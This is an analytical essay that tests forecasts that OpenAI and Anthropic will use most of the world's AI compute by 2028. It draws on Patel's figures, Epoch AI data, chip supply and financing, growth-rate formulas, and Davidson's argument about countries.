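An actor can gain share faster than world growth would otherwise allow by taking over chips that others already use. A transferred chip narrows the gap twice as much as a new one, because the actor gains it and a rival loses it. If an actor has 20 units of compute and everyone else has 80, it needs 60 new units to draw level, but only 30 if it takes them from the others.

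Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is the clearest example so far of a transfer of existing compute. The data center's capacity equalled a quarter of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the deal, which also includes part of a second data center, costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. A government could also seize data centers on its territory, and then neither chip production nor price would limit the transfer.

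Leasing helps an actor reach a majority of the compute in use, but not of the compute owned. A laboratory could in principle use more than half of the world's compute while owning almost none of it.

For now, long contracts make such transfers less common. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI, and so keeps the same chips for several years. A rival would have to buy out those contracts or wait for them to end. Used chips are easier to get, and *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), reports that Nvidia points to an active resale market. But when the world's stock of chips triples each year, those more than two years old make up only about a tenth of it, so a laboratory with 20% of the world's compute could buy all of them and still not have a majority.

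### When chips wear out

The speed limit also assumes that rivals don't lose compute as their chips wear out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a likely lifespan of three to six years for Nvidia's AI chips. According to SpaceDaily, critics such as the investor Michael Burry consider two or three years realistic, while Nvidia defends the industry's estimate of four to six. Nvidia has an interest in the longer estimate, because customers will pay more for chips that last. SpaceDaily also cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%.

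The dispute over how long chips last matters little while the stock triples every year, because few of the chips are old. If every chip fails after exactly three years, an actor that starts with 20% of the stock and takes 60% of all new chips reaches half in 1.2 years, compared with 1.3 years if no chips fail.

At 10% growth, the result depends heavily on how long chips last. The same actor would need 2.2 years to reach a majority if chips last three years, 4.1 years if they last six, and 14.5 years if they never wear out (own calculation, assuming that the actor's chips are initially as old as everyone else's). When chips wear out within a few years, most new chips replace old ones, so shares can change quickly even though the total grows slowly. A slowdown in world growth would therefore protect rivals for much less than 14.5 years, unless chips last far longer than either side of the dispute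 claims.

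## The view that two laboratories will use most AI compute by the end of 2028

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), Dylan Patel predicted that the two laboratories would control most of the world's "usable flops" by the end of 2028, meaning the operations that chips can perform on real AI work. He means control through use, rather than ownership.

Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and data centers to this industry. The firm probably knows more about contracts and construction than most outsiders, but it benefits when customers believe that compute is scarce and valuable. Patel made the forecast in a podcast interview, using round numbers and mostly not explaining how he derived them. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), added his own, more aggressive extrapolation.

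### Patel's figures

According to Patel, OpenAI started 2026 with 2 GW and Anthropic with less, and both will end the year above 5 GW. He estimates that the pair takes about 30% of the compute added in 2026. Judging from contracts they have already signed, he expects them to take 40–50% in 2027, and to be taking half by the end of that year. He expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028. Starting from 4 GW for the pair, and using 45% for 2027, his figures give this path (last two columns: own calculation):

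| Year | World additions | The pair's share of additions | The pair's additions | The pair's total at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 9 GW | 13 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 22.5 GW | 35.5 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | no figure given | | |

The first row doesn't quite fit Patel's other statements. If each laboratory grew from 2 GW to 5 GW, the two would add only 6 GW, which is 20% of the world figure of 30 GW. Either the laboratories end the year at about 6.5 GW each, or the world figure is for whole facilities while the laboratories' figures are for IT power. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about overheads, 30 GW of facility power is about 21 GW of IT power, and 6 GW would be 29% of that (own calculation). Patel doesn't say which kind of power he means.

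Patel then argues that gigawatts understate the pair's gains, because the newest chips do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation. Based on chip specifications and Epoch AI's power figures, a gigawatt of GB200 chips provides only about 1.75 times as much compute as a gigawatt of H100s (own calculation). Patel may mean performance in practice, which has improved faster than the specifications.

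Dwarkesh Patel's simpler extrapolation supposes that each laboratory triples its power every year while the world's total doubles. Each laboratory would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to 6 GW at the end of that year, 18 GW at the end of 2027 and 54 GW at the end of 2028. This almost matches Dylan Patel's path through 2027, with 36 GW for the pair instead of 35.5 GW. But in 2028 the pair would have to add 72 GW, more than Dylan Patel expects the whole world to add that year. Dylan Patel replied that reaching 100 GW together by then "may be a little difficult".

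### How the laboratories could outbid everyone else

Patel says the share is rising because OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from a megawatt of compute than anyone else. A megawatt typically costs $10–15 million a year to rent. When OpenAI served GPT-4 on Nvidia's older chips, it earned less than the compute cost. Current models earn well above the cost, and Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt.

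Suppose a laboratory rents a megawatt for $13 million and earns $50 million by running models on it for customers. That leaves $37 million, enough to rent almost three more megawatts for research and training. If the research produces a better model, customers pay more for it and revenue per megawatt rises. The laboratory can then offer more for the next megawatt.

Other companies cannot bid as much. Patel says that almost anyone can cover a rent of $10–15 million per megawatt by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer lets others run, and selling access to it. At $25 million or more, many of these companies would lose money, while a laboratory earning $50 million would still profit. Owners of spare compute, including rival AI developers, would then often earn more by renting it to the laboratories than by using it themselves. SpaceX already rents compute to Anthropic and Google,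 and by Patel's account it charged them $25–40 million per megawatt, far above the usual rent.

However, the $50 million figure overstates what a laboratory can afford to pay per megawatt, because only the compute that serves customers earns revenue directly. Patel estimates that laboratories use about 40% of their compute to serve customers and 60% for research and training. Revenue therefore averages $20 million per megawatt across all their compute. After $13 million for compute, $7 million is left for staff, other costs and higher bids (own calculation).

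Anthropic's margin seems somewhat better. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, citing Fortune's reporting on the company's prospectus, gives revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. That is about $2.10 of revenue per dollar of compute. If Anthropic's compute cost $10–15 million per megawatt, its company-wide revenue was about $21–31 million per megawatt (own calculation). That revenue is well above the usual rent, but Anthropic could not pay SpaceX's prices for its whole fleet without higher revenue or outside money.

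A laboratory can still pay such prices for a small part of its fleet. The next purchase depends on how much the additional megawatt would earn, and a company that is turning customers away can use all of it to serve them. Its older contracts keep their lower prices, so Anthropic's average price could be much lower than what it pays SpaceX. The SpaceX deal is therefore little evidence of what Anthropic could pay for half of the world's new compute.

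The evidence is weaker for OpenAI. Epoch AI (You and Bye) put OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at just over $40 billion a year, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. If OpenAI had 3–4 GW by then, it earned about $10–13 million a year per megawatt (own calculation), which is roughly what the compute costs. Patel's mechanism doesn't require both laboratories to have a large margin, but his forecast depends on both continuing to buy compute.

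They can also expand with borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom guarantees part of the repayment on $30 billion of the debt, and the other $4.5 billion was lent without that guarantee at 8.5% interest. Separate loans of $15.2 billion pay for data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Anthropic announced this program when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, so lenders were relying on future growth. Borrowing lets a laboratory expand well before its profits could pay for the hardware, which makes Patel's mechanism faster than reinvestment alone would.

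Most compute, however, is never auctioned. Patel points out that a typical cloud company needs a signed customer contract before it can borrow money to build, so it agrees on a price long before the chips are running. He therefore expects most compute to sell for under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. SpaceX and Meta are exceptions because they can build first and look for the best offer later. The two laboratories' growth thus depends at least as much on signing contracts early as on outbidding others for finished data centers.

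In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Patel also explains that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, funds smaller cloud companies to keep the market from depending on a few giants. This makes the ownership of chips less concentrated, but not necessarily their use. CoreWeave, one of the smaller cloud companies, rents compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Patel's forecast also assumes that governments and safety concerns don't hold the laboratories back. He thinks a laboratory that can't release its best model will lose its advantage in revenue per megawatt as competitors catch up, and will then no longer be able to outbid them. When he gave the interview, OpenAI had recently paused training for two weeks, and he called the slowdown at the laboratories "huge".

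### Testing the 2028 date

Patel gives no figure for the pair's share of additions in 2028, but the share his forecast requires can be calculated from his other figures and the world's installed capacity at the start of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power. This estimate is the chips' rated power multiplied by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

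Business Today (2026) cites a Stanford report with almost the same total, 29.6 GW, of which the chips themselves use 11.8 GW. The ratio is again 2.5, so Stanford probably used the same data. In IT power, the total is about 21 GW, or perhaps 17 GW (own calculation) without the chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on. A range of 15–30 GW covers all of these definitions.

Let B be the world's capacity at the start of 2026 and f the pair's share of additions in 2028. The world ends 2028 with B + 30 + 50 + 70 gigawatts, and the pair with its 35.5 GW from the end of 2027 plus 70f. For the pair to have exactly half:

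**35.5 + 70f = (B + 150)/2, so f = (B + 79)/140**

The two laboratories need 67% of 2028 additions to reach a majority if B is 15 GW, and 78% if B is 30 GW (own calculation). If they took 50% of additions in 2027 instead of 45%, they would need about 4 percentage points less in 2028.

A majority is harder for the two laboratories to reach under Dylan Patel's own numbers. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that the forecast implied more than 200 GW of world compute by the end of 2028, and Dylan Patel agreed. Only 150 GW of that would be added from 2026 to 2028, so the world would have started 2026 with about 50 GW, far more than Epoch AI estimates. The two laboratories would then need 92% of the compute added in 2028 to reach a majority by the end of that year (own calculation).

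Counting compute instead of gigawatts makes a majority easier for the pair to reach, because it gives more weight to recent additions, of which the pair takes a larger share. Suppose performance per watt doubles every year. If the average chip at the start of 2026 provides one unit of compute per gigawatt, the chips added in 2026, 2027 and 2028 provide two, four and eight. The world then adds 60, 200 and 560 units in those years. The pair starts with 4 units and gains 18 in 2026 and 90 in 2027, so it enters 2028 with 112. If the world starts with 21 units, it ends 2028 with 841. To reach half of that, the pair needs 308.5 of the 560 units added in 2028, or 55%.

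A doubling every year is faster than chip specifications support. Nvidia's H100 and GB200 came out about two years apart, so a gain of 1.75x between them is about 1.3x a year. The table gives the share of 2028 additions that the pair would need in each case (own calculation):

| World capacity at the start of 2026 | Counting gigawatts | Performance per watt grows 1.3x a year | Performance per watt doubles every year |
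|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GW | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| 21 GW | 71% | 62% | 55% |
| 30 GW | 78% | 65% | 56% |

However fast chips improve, the pair must take more than half of additions in at least one period to reach a majority. This follows from the averaging rule, since better chips only change how much each period counts. In the interview, Patel describes the higher performance of new chips as "another multiplier" on the pair's half of additions. But if the pair's share of additions stopped at 50%, it would end 2028 with 41% of the world's gigawatts, or 47% of its compute if performance per watt doubled every year (own calculation, starting from 21 GW).

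Chip efficiency alone could give the pair a majority only if its chips were more efficient than those other buyers got in the same year. If the pair got 45% of new gigawatts, its chips would have to provide 22% more compute per watt than everyone else's for it to get half of new compute (own calculation). There was no sign of such an advantage at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of Anthropic's power and provide only about three quarters as much compute per watt as the Nvidia and Google chips Anthropic uses.

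Patel's forecast therefore depends on the two laboratories' share of additions continuing to rise after it passes half. If that share rises by 15 points a year, from 30% to 45% and then 60%, they would end 2028 with 43–47% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts. They would have 48–50% of the compute if performance per watt grows 1.3x a year, and about 53% if it doubles each year (own calculation). If they keep taking 60% of additions and the world adds about 95 GW in 2029, the middle of Patel's range, they would pass half of the gigawatts around the end of that year. So if his figures through 2027 are right, his date is plausible for compute but about a year too early for power.

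Patel said that the two laboratories would need to take 70–80% of the capacity added in 2028 to reach a combined 100 GW, that this would disrupt the market, and that they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt. He also doubted that Google, Meta and Amazon would be willing to sell so much. Starting from 35.5 GW, the pair would need 92% of additions if the world adds 70 GW in 2028, or 81% if it adds 80 GW, which Patel considers the upper limit (own calculation). Half of the world's gigawatts at the end of 2028 would be 83–90 GW, so a majority would still require about the share of additions that he considers disruptive.

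### Capacity and contracts in late 2026

Reports from later in 2026 give lower figures for the laboratories than Patel's path. Patel had said in an earlier interview that it would be possible but "really tough" for Anthropic to get well above 5 GW by the end of the year. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information, gives 5 GW for 2026, 9.5 GW for 2027 and over 15 GW for 2028. *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* (The Indian Express) cites two people who knew the company's plans and expected more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and twice as much in 2027. The two reports may describe the same plan in different units, since 5 GW of facility power is about 3.5 GW of IT power (own calculation).

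Less information is available about OpenAI. Epoch AI reported in May that some outside forecasters expected each laboratory to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, and that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example of the latter.

On these figures, Anthropic would add 3.5–4.5 GW in 2027 and OpenAI 6–7 GW. Together they would add 19–23% of the 50 GW that Patel expects the world to add, or 27–33% if his 50 GW is facility power (own calculation). Both ranges are well below his 40–50%, and the gap is too large to come from rounding. OpenAI may have raised its plans since the spring, and Patel may know of contracts that these reports leave out.

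SpaceX could close the gap. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW from SpaceX. If all of that arrived in 2027, the two laboratories would take 39–43% of the AI compute added worldwide that year (own calculation). But Musk gave no delivery schedule, neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has announced a contract, and Musk has an interest in showing strong demand for SpaceX's compute. SpaceX had only 1.7 GW at the end of September, although Musk said he was highly confident of adding 10 GW in 2027.

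Anthropic's existing agreements with SpaceX could also end early. They are worth up to $120.5 billion and run into 2029, but once their initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could take the compute back for its own models or sell it to a higher bidder, and Anthropic could leave if prices fall.

Spending on other contracts is growing quickly. In September, Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, put Anthropic's commitments at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. By November, Anthropic's prospectus showed $895.4 billion committed through 2045 to computing power and chip deals, according to The Indian Express. The totals may not cover the same kinds of contract, so the increase since September is uncertain.

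At $13 million per megawatt a year, $895.4 billion plus OpenAI's $750 billion would pay for about 25 GW for five years (own calculation). The conversion is rough because some of the money buys chips without a data center and some contracts last much longer than five years, but 25 GW is less than a third of the 83–90 GW that the two laboratories would need for half of the world's gigawatts. They still have time to sign more contracts for 2028, and lenders seem willing to finance them. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone designed their financing platform to support more than 20 GW for frontier laboratories through 2028.

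The pace of construction also limits how soon the two laboratories could reach a majority. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic's New Carlisle site, built by Amazon, as the largest in operation in November, with about 1 GW of IT power. OpenAI's site in Abilene had about 0.8 GW. To take 67–78% of additions in 2028, the two laboratories would need to add about fifty times New Carlisle's capacity in that year. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported in September that both were looking for sites of 20–30 MW because their gigawatt projects were running late. It would take more than thirty such sites to provide one gigawatt.

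If the laboratories follow the reported plans and the extra SpaceX capacity doesn't arrive, they will end 2027 with about 21 GW of the world's capacity instead of 35.5 GW. They would then need 92% of the capacity added in 2028 for a majority in gigawatts. Even if performance per watt doubled every year, they would need 64% of the 2028 additions for a majority in compute (own calculation), around three times the share that the same plans imply for 2027.

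## The view that the leaders' growth will slow before they hold a majority

The leading laboratories can outgrow the rest of the industry only while they have room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could run out of room within a few years if they keep growing much faster than everyone else. Their growth would then slow to the rate at which chip makers expand the world total.

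If the two laboratories still wanted to grow 4x a year at that point, the world's compute would have to grow 4x a year too, and so would the amount added each year. At the usual 30% yearly gain in compute per dollar, spending on chips and data centers would have to grow 3.1x a year. Compute per dollar seems to have improved faster than that in 2025, when the industry installed 2.7 times as much compute as the year before while the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70%. If that continued, spending would have to grow 2.5x a year. At these two rates, annual spending would rise from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI uses for 2027 to $16–29 trillion in 2030 (own calculation), or roughly a seventh to a quarter of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

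This is a strong argument that the laboratories' growth will slow, but it doesn't imply that they will stay below half. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories to slow down, dominate the industry, or both. If the pair could take over any chip in the world, it would run out of chips to take over only as its share approached 100%, long after it had a majority. Convergence would prevent a majority only if much of the world's compute were unavailable to the pair, or if something slowed the pair more than its rivals, since slowing everyone equally would leave the shares unchanged.

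### Compute that its owners keep

About a third of the world's AI compute is probably unavailable to the pair for now. It consists of the half of Google's compute that doesn't serve its cloud business, the compute Meta owns (roughly 10% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI), and China's 10%, which American laboratories probably can't rent. To hold half of the world total, the pair would need about three quarters of the rest (own calculation). That is possible, but the pair would have to displace most other cloud customers, including the laboratories of Google and SpaceX wherever they use the same data centers.

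Google has already had reason to regret selling chips to Anthropic. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Patel says that Google sold Anthropic about a million TPU v7 chips before demand for its own Gemini models jumped. When Google then asked TSMC for more chips, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026. Patel pieced this together from supply-chain data and admits that he can't be sure of it. Google has since rented compute from SpaceX at several times the usual price, so it is unlikely to give up much of its own cheaply.

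Meta might sell more readily. Patel expects it to compare what its own models would earn with what OpenAI or Anthropic would pay. The better Meta's models do, the less it will rent out. The headroom therefore grows when a rival gives up on building leading models and shrinks when one catches up.

### How fast chip production can grow

Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit on AI compute will be the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only one company, ASML, makes them in volume. ASML could make about 70 in 2026 and should make about 80 in 2027, and only a little over 100 a year by 2030. New chip factories also take two to three years to build, while a data center takes less than a year.

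Patel calculates how much compute these machines allow. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer processors, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips raise the total to about 2 million. A machine handles around 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

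Chip makers already have 250–300 machines and should have around 700 by the end of the decade. If every one of them made only AI chips, they could produce 200 GW a year. Patel expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, so additions could grow from there by at most 1.6x a year in power, or 2.1x in compute if performance per watt improves 1.3x a year (own calculation). Additions have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Phones and computers need these machines too, which lowers the limit, but Patel's calculation also leaves out ASML's rapid improvements to the machines, which would raise it.

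Production could expand faster if suppliers expected more demand. Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $50 billion, so it would make sense for AI companies to pay for more machines. Patel still doubts that they will in the next few years. Demand takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain, where Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines. At the time of his earlier interview, Zeiss didn't think it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year, but by August it thought it would.

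Near-term forecasts differ widely. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that data centers will add about 50 GW in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25 GW. The paper counts more than 24 GW at just 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction, which makes Gerstner's figure look too low. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may arrive in the near term, because of shortages of workers and gas turbines, slow permits and local opposition. The 50 GW forecast and the Goldman Sachs estimate could both be right, since companies announce many projects long before they start building.

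Even if the data centers are ready on time, there may not be enough chips to fill them. Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that the company had at different times been short of memory, assembled servers, data-center capacity or "some random component", according to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026). The memory maker SK Hynix thinks its shortage could last until 2030. But some parts of the supply chain can still expand very quickly. Broadcom doubled TPU compute in a single quarter, mostly by shipping about 65% more chips, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

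If Patel's forecasts for new capacity are right, the world's AI compute will grow about 2.9x in 2026, 2.4x in 2027, 2.1x in 2028 and 1.9x in 2029 (own calculation, starting from 21 GW and assuming performance per watt improves 1.3x a year). A laboratory could not keep growing its compute 4x a year for long under those conditions, but its share could still rise as long as its compute grew faster than the world's.

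### Who loses out in a shortage

A chip shortage slows the growth of the total, but it can raise or lower the leaders' share, depending on who gets the chips that remain. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the pair has 20 of them. In a normal year chip makers deliver 200 more, of which the pair gets 60, and its share rises to 27%. Now suppose a shortage cuts deliveries to 150 (own calculation):

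| New compute the pair gets | The pair's growth | The pair's share at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units, because it outbids other buyers | 4x | 32% |
| 45 units, the same fraction as before | 3.25x | 26% |
| 30 units, because owners keep more for themselves | 2.5x | 20% |

The pair's growth can also slow while its share rises more than it would have without the shortage. If the pair gets 50 of the 150 units, its growth drops to 3.5x, but its share rises to 28%.

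The buyers that earn the most from compute have been able to outbid others for it. Patel says some AI laboratories agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour to rent an H100 on contracts of two to three years, although the chip costs about $1.40 an hour to buy and run over five years. When a smaller customer's contract ends, the cloud company can offer the chips to whoever pays the most.

But higher prices also hurt a fast-growing buyer more, because a smaller share of its compute is under old contracts at low prices. After a year of 4x growth, 75% of an actor's compute is new, compared with 64% after 2.75x growth. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion when he testified, or three times the bill for 2025. If compute per dollar improved by the usual 30%, three times the spending would buy 3.9 times the compute. If the price of compute rose by 30% instead, it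 would buy only 2.3 times as much (own calculation). OpenAI's growth is probably somewhere in between, because it rents most of its chips on five-year contracts.

Ordering early also helps companies secure scarce supply. Nvidia committed to buying TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity well before Google and Amazon did, and got most of it as a result, according to Patel. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that Micron, another memory maker, has already sold more than 75% of its supply for fiscal 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed large contracts for 2027, so a shortage that year would probably raise their share. A shortage in 2028 or later could raise or lower it, because Google, Meta and Amazon will have had time to reserve more chips.

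### Financing

OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside money than Google or Meta, so a credit squeeze would probably slow them more. But in August 2026, Epoch AI looked at the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's TPUs and data centers and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' compute.

Guarantees from suppliers made this debt cheaper. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the part that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the rest, though investors in the rest would also be repaid after the others in a default. Google promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, the company that rents the data centers for Anthropic, stops paying. Both suppliers earn more when Anthropic deploys more TPUs, so they have a reason to keep offering guarantees.

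This is good evidence that Anthropic can pay for its next few gigawatts, but not that the pair could pay for half of the world's compute. On Patel's figures, the pair will have 13 GW at the end of 2026 and would need 83–90 GW two years later. At about $45 billion per gigawatt, the level of debt in Epoch AI's study, the added capacity would cost $3.2–3.5 trillion, more than sixty times the total debt in the study (own calculation). Patel expects the whole industry to invest about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029 and to borrow roughly $5 trillion of it. The pair would therefore need a large part of the money available, and its suppliers might not be able to guarantee that much debt.

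Some lenders and investors were already more cautious in November. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in a month. The cloud company CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, and its chief executive said it wouldn't expand at any cost, according to Fakti.bg. *Heroes have flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports Altman saying that people still trust Nvidia's guarantees, but his company, OpenAI, benefits if they do. Altman also warned that several chip makers are counting on the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If those customers buy less than suppliers expect, suppliers will be less willing to guarantee the next round of debt.

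Higher interest rates would slow nearly everyone. Ontiveros and colleagues think rates will have to rise to finance the construction planned for 2027. Google, Amazon and Meta now borrow too, because they spend nearly all the cash they generate on data centers. A laboratory that earns much more per chip than its competitors could keep borrowing at rates they can't afford, so expensive credit alone doesn't guarantee convergence.

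### Training pauses and withheld models

A pause or a withheld model slows only the laboratory that does it, so it affects shares more directly than a general shortage. Patel thinks that without safety restrictions the leading laboratories could earn $100 million or more per megawatt while paying $50 million for it. Withholding models would reduce that advantage, and he says the regulation that the American laboratories support slows them more than it slows Chinese developers of open-weight models. Restrictions on building data centers, such as the moratoriums he mentions in Texas, reduce the supply for every company that builds there.

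A short training pause doesn't in itself reduce a laboratory's compute. OpenAI's two-week pause didn't cancel any contracts that Patel mentions, and new chips could keep arriving. The effect would be much larger if a laboratory stopped adding compute. Suppose it stops for d years while everyone else keeps growing by the factor r. Its odds fall by the factor r^d, and it then has to make up the loss at its usual growth ratio a/r. The total delay is:

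**delay to one half = d × ln a / ln(a/r)**

At 4x growth for the laboratory and 2.75x for everyone else, each month without new compute delays a majority by 3.7 months, and a six-month halt delays it by almost two years (own calculation). The delay is longer if the laboratory's lead in growth is smaller. A ban on releasing new models would take longer to have this effect, because the laboratory would still receive the compute it had already ordered. Its supply of new compute would fall only after lower revenue led it to sign fewer contracts.

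### How long the advantage has to last

Several of these limits would weaken the leaders' advantage gradually. Let g be the natural logarithm of an actor's growth ratio today, and suppose that g halves every h years. After t years it has fallen to g × 2^(−t/h). Because the logarithm of the odds rises at that rate, adding up the rise from today gives:

total rise in the logarithm of the odds after t years = (g × h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

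The second bracket gets closer and closer to 1, so the total rise can never exceed g × h / ln 2. Undoing the logarithm gives a limit on how much the odds can grow:

**largest possible increase in the odds = exp(g × h / ln 2)**

Here exp(x) means e to the power of x. An actor whose advantage fades like this keeps growing faster than everyone else forever, but its share still levels off. To reach a majority it has to multiply its odds by (1 − s)/s, which is possible only if:

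**h > ln 2 × ln((1 − s)/s) / g**

In Epoch AI's illustration, the pair starts with 20% and a growth ratio of 4/2.75, so g is 0.375. The pair reaches a majority only if its advantage takes more than about 2.6 years to halve. From 30%, about 1.6 years is enough, while an actor with 10% would need 4.1 years. With the same initial growth ratio, the outcomes are (own calculation):

| Time for the advantage to halve | Final share from 20% | Years to one half from 20% | Final share from 30% | Years to one half from 30% |
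|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | never | 42% | never |
| 2 years | 42% | never | 56% | 4.4 |
| 3 years | 56% | 8.4 | 68% | 3.2 |
| 4 years | 68% | 5.9 | 79% | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 79% | 5.2 | 86% | 2.7 |
| Never halves | approaches 100% | 3.7 | approaches 100% | 2.3 |

Small differences in how fast the growth advantage shrinks can determine whether an actor ever reaches a majority. An actor that starts with 20% never does if its advantage halves every two years, but it takes 8.4 years if the advantage halves every three years and 5.9 years if it halves every four. Half of the total rise in the logarithm of the actor's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) comes before the advantage has halved once, so an actor that starts with 20% has to reach 33% by then or it will never reach half.

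The formula assumes that the advantage fades towards zero. If a small part of it lasts, the actor's share keeps rising. An actor that would otherwise stop at 42% could reach half in about six more years if it kept growing 5% faster than everyone else (own calculation). The advantage could also end abruptly, for example when the leaders have rented all the compute that others are willing to offer.

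OpenAI's plans give a rough idea of how fast its advantage might fade. If its internal forecast for 2027 means 12 GW, as Epoch AI assumes, its power capacity would grow about 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, down from roughly 3x in each of the previous two years. Most of the slowdown would come in 2027. If OpenAI starts that year with 5–6 GW, its capacity would grow only 2.0–2.4x during the year.

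Adjusted for better chips, that is 2.6–3.1x in compute, not far above the 2.4x that Patel's figures imply for the world. OpenAI's growth ratio would fall from 1.46 in 2025 (Epoch AI's power-based estimate) to about 1.2 in 2027, so its advantage would halve in about two years. If the advantage kept shrinking at this rate, OpenAI's share would rise from 11% and level off at about 27%. For OpenAI alone to reach a majority, its advantage would have to take almost twice as long to halve (own calculation).

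This is the best evidence that a leader could slow down well before it has half of the world's AI compute, but it depends heavily on the estimates used. If OpenAI has 5 GW at the end of 2026, its growth advantage takes about six years to halve, and if it has 6 GW, about one year. By the spending-based estimate, OpenAI was barely outgrowing everyone else in 2025, so the same plan would widen that advantage. OpenAI may also have raised its plans since the spring. According to Fakti.bg, Nvidia announced in August that OpenAI had committed to building 12 GW by 2030, but that figure may include only systems with Nvidia's chips.

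Anthropic shows no clear sign of slowing. Its spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to a reported $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. In February, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to 7x a year since July 2025, from 10x before, and that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger. But by the end of March, Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion.

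## The view that a lead widens the growth gap

Being ahead might help an actor grow faster still, which would widen its growth advantage over time. It would then reach a majority sooner than the formulas with constant growth rates suggest. Tom Davidson made the best-known argument of this kind, which is about countries, in an August 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought. He describes his conclusions there as tentative.

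### Davidson's argument about countries

If countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But Davidson expects growth to stop being exponential after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include automating both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on machines that do the work of people, and use the extra output from those machines to build more of them. Its growth rate would rise as its economy got bigger, which is called superexponential growth.

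In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. If Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant that is the same for every country, its output after t years is:

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

The denominator shrinks over time, and it shrinks faster for a country with a larger Y₀. The biggest country therefore grows fastest from the beginning, and its lead keeps increasing.

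Davidson also explains this by measuring the lead in years. If one country produces 50% more than another and both grow 3% a year, it is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead if both follow the same accelerating path. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead spans seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much. In AI compute, an actor 50% larger than a rival is only about five months ahead when both grow 2.75x a year. If growth sped up to 10x a year, the same five-month lead would make it 2.5 times as large (own calculation).

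Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

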